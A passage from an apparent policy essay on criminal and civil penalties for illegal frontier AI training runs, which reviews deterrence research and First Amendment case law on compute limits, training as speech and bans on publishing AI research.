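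Helland and Tabarrok did find a deterrent effect from California's "three strikes" law, under which a third conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something that didn't count as one. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among those with two strikes. However, the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

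The remaining study, by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, was a randomized trial of ways to get people to pay overdue court fines. The threat of going to jail soon was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the stay would be short. Nagin concludes that lengthening a short sentence can deter, while lengthening an already long one adds little or nothing. If he is right, the difference between a fine and a year in prison matters much more for deterrence than the difference between 10 years and the 20 in S. 5493.

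Tom Tyler of Yale reaches a similar conclusion in a newer review, *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024). He finds that people respond most to how likely they think punishment is. He also reports that deterrence is an expensive way to get small gains in compliance and that other approaches work at least as well for less money.

The research on companies is weaker. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies of how legal measures affect corporate offending. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. Regulatory policy, such as inspections, had a consistent effect on individuals but not on companies. Older and less rigorous studies found stronger effects, which is a reason to suspect the true effects are small.

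The same researchers analyzed 58 studies two years later in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). Regulatory policy was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, and its results varied between types of study. Combining approaches worked consistently on both companies and individuals. The researchers recommend regular inspections with some education and cooperation, backed by other measures.

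This finding is the most useful one for an AI regulator, but it should be treated with caution. The nonprofit 3ie, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues and high confidence in the 2014 one by Simpson and colleagues. In *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), the criminologist John Braithwaite praised the 2016 review but noted that the underlying studies were limited for most of its tests. In 2020 the researchers published a protocol for an updated review, and 3ie lists that review as ongoing.

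Price-fixing cases provide some evidence about whether prison deters executives. Officials in the US Justice Department's antitrust division have described international cartels that stayed out of the American market because their members feared prison. These are prosecutors' anecdotes, but price-fixing defendants resemble AI executives much more than Richmond's gun offenders do. Prison sentences for price-fixing were also short by American standards, averaging about a year and a half in the 2010s.

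### Large companies and hidden developers

A handful of large companies would be easy to watch, since their clusters are hard to hide and dozens of employees know about each run. If the chance of discovery is already high, a large fine and an order to delete the model should deter most boards, and a year or two in prison should worry most executives. The head of a listed company also has a lot of social and economic standing to lose, and Nagin points out that people can lose theirs through an arrest alone.

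Developers who hide their work are harder to deter. Nagin's evidence suggests that a 50 percent chance of four years in prison would deter more people than a 10 percent chance of 20 years, although both average two years. A legislature would therefore probably achieve more by funding chip registers and inspectors than by using very long sentences to make up for a low chance of discovery.

None of these studies looked at anything quite like an illegal frontier training run. Researchers can measure how sentences affect car theft because thousands of people steal cars, but there may be only one illegal run in a decade. Whoever attempts it might accept a high risk of prison because they expect to become enormously rich or believe that someone worse will otherwise build superintelligence first. With such a person, the authorities' power to intervene before the run ends matters more than the threat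 of a sentence.

The evidence supports civil penalties as the usual response to a company that can pay them, and prison for individuals who knowingly break the rule, especially by hiding a training run or ignoring an order to stop. It gives little support to a 20-year maximum as a deterrent. Anyone who wants sentences that long has to argue that offenders deserve them or that keeping offenders in prison makes the public safer. The public safety argument is weak for a developer whose skills will be out of date in five years.

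### Does the First Amendment protect training?

An American developer could challenge a criminal or civil limit on training as a violation of free speech. A court that treats training as speech may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The government has an easier test to meet if the court treats training as conduct with an expressive side.

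The easier test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law served an important government interest in running the draft, that interest was unrelated to suppressing his message, and the law restricted expression no more than necessary.

Computer code falls in between. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon under its export rules. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the source code was speech and that requiring a license to publish it was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals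 court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but applied the *O'Brien* test because code also makes a machine do something.

Bernstein and Junger wrote programs that other people could read. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that model weights are different because no human writes them and even experts struggle to interpret them. It concludes that safety rules for frontier models should face the *O'Brien* test at most. It compares such rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning an effigy.

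Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model is a compilation of speech and that its developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose the training data. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. He notes that digital photographs, like language models, are unreadable as raw numbers, yet the First Amendment protects them. He therefore thinks laws regulating a language model's size should face strict scrutiny, though he accepts that some national security laws survive it.

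Paradis is persuasive about a law that dictates what goes into the training data, but a compute limit doesn't do that. A developer can train on Fox News, MSNBC or both with the same number of operations. Supporters of a limit could argue that the law targets computation and not expression, an argument that Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* attributes to them.

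The best precedent against compute limits may be *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large newspapers paid. The Supreme Court struck the tax down, although it didn't depend on what the newspapers printed. An AI company could argue that compute is its paper and ink, and that a limit similarly singles out a few large speakers. But Minnesota's tax applied only to the press, so a compute limit that also covers weather and protein models is much easier to defend than one that covers only language models.

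No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects training itself. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes that reasoning, while Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) defends a view similar to the judge's. Neither side's argument settles whether training is protected, because a court could protect a model's answers without protecting every run that produces a model.

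Elon Musk's xAI has come closest to raising it. The company sued to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and a judge refused a preliminary injunction on March 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether the law is constitutional, as law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses, and xAI has appealed. In a separate suit over Colorado's AI discrimination law, xAI argues that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The US Justice Department joined that case on xAI's side, and a magistrate judge paused enforcement before any ruling on an injunction, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*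 reports. The federal government could find xAI's argument awkward if Congress ever asked it to enforce a limit on training.

### Limiting compute and banning research

A law against publishing AI research would be much harder to defend. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat it as a classic prior restraint, a government order that blocks publication. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional and allow them only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A paper on a more efficient training method would rarely meet the test, because someone would still have to use the method to build a dangerous model. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, which would restrict such research, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the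 legal obstacle.

A compute limit leaves researchers free to publish, teach and criticize. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights. They also expect a government approval system for models to survive in court even if it involves some speech, because it has procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick access to a judge. An AI licensing law should include both, in case a court decides that training is partly speech.

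The threat of prison makes a research ban even more vulnerable. When the Supreme Court struck down a law against indecent material online in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it noted that criminal penalties may lead people to stay silent rather than risk breaking an unclear law. Congress doesn't need a research ban to punish someone who gives an unlicensed developer detailed instructions and wants the illegal run to succeed, because that person can be guilty as an accomplice once unlicensed training is a crime. The First Amendment is unlikely to protect them. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. Someone who posts a new training method for everyone to read has no such intent.
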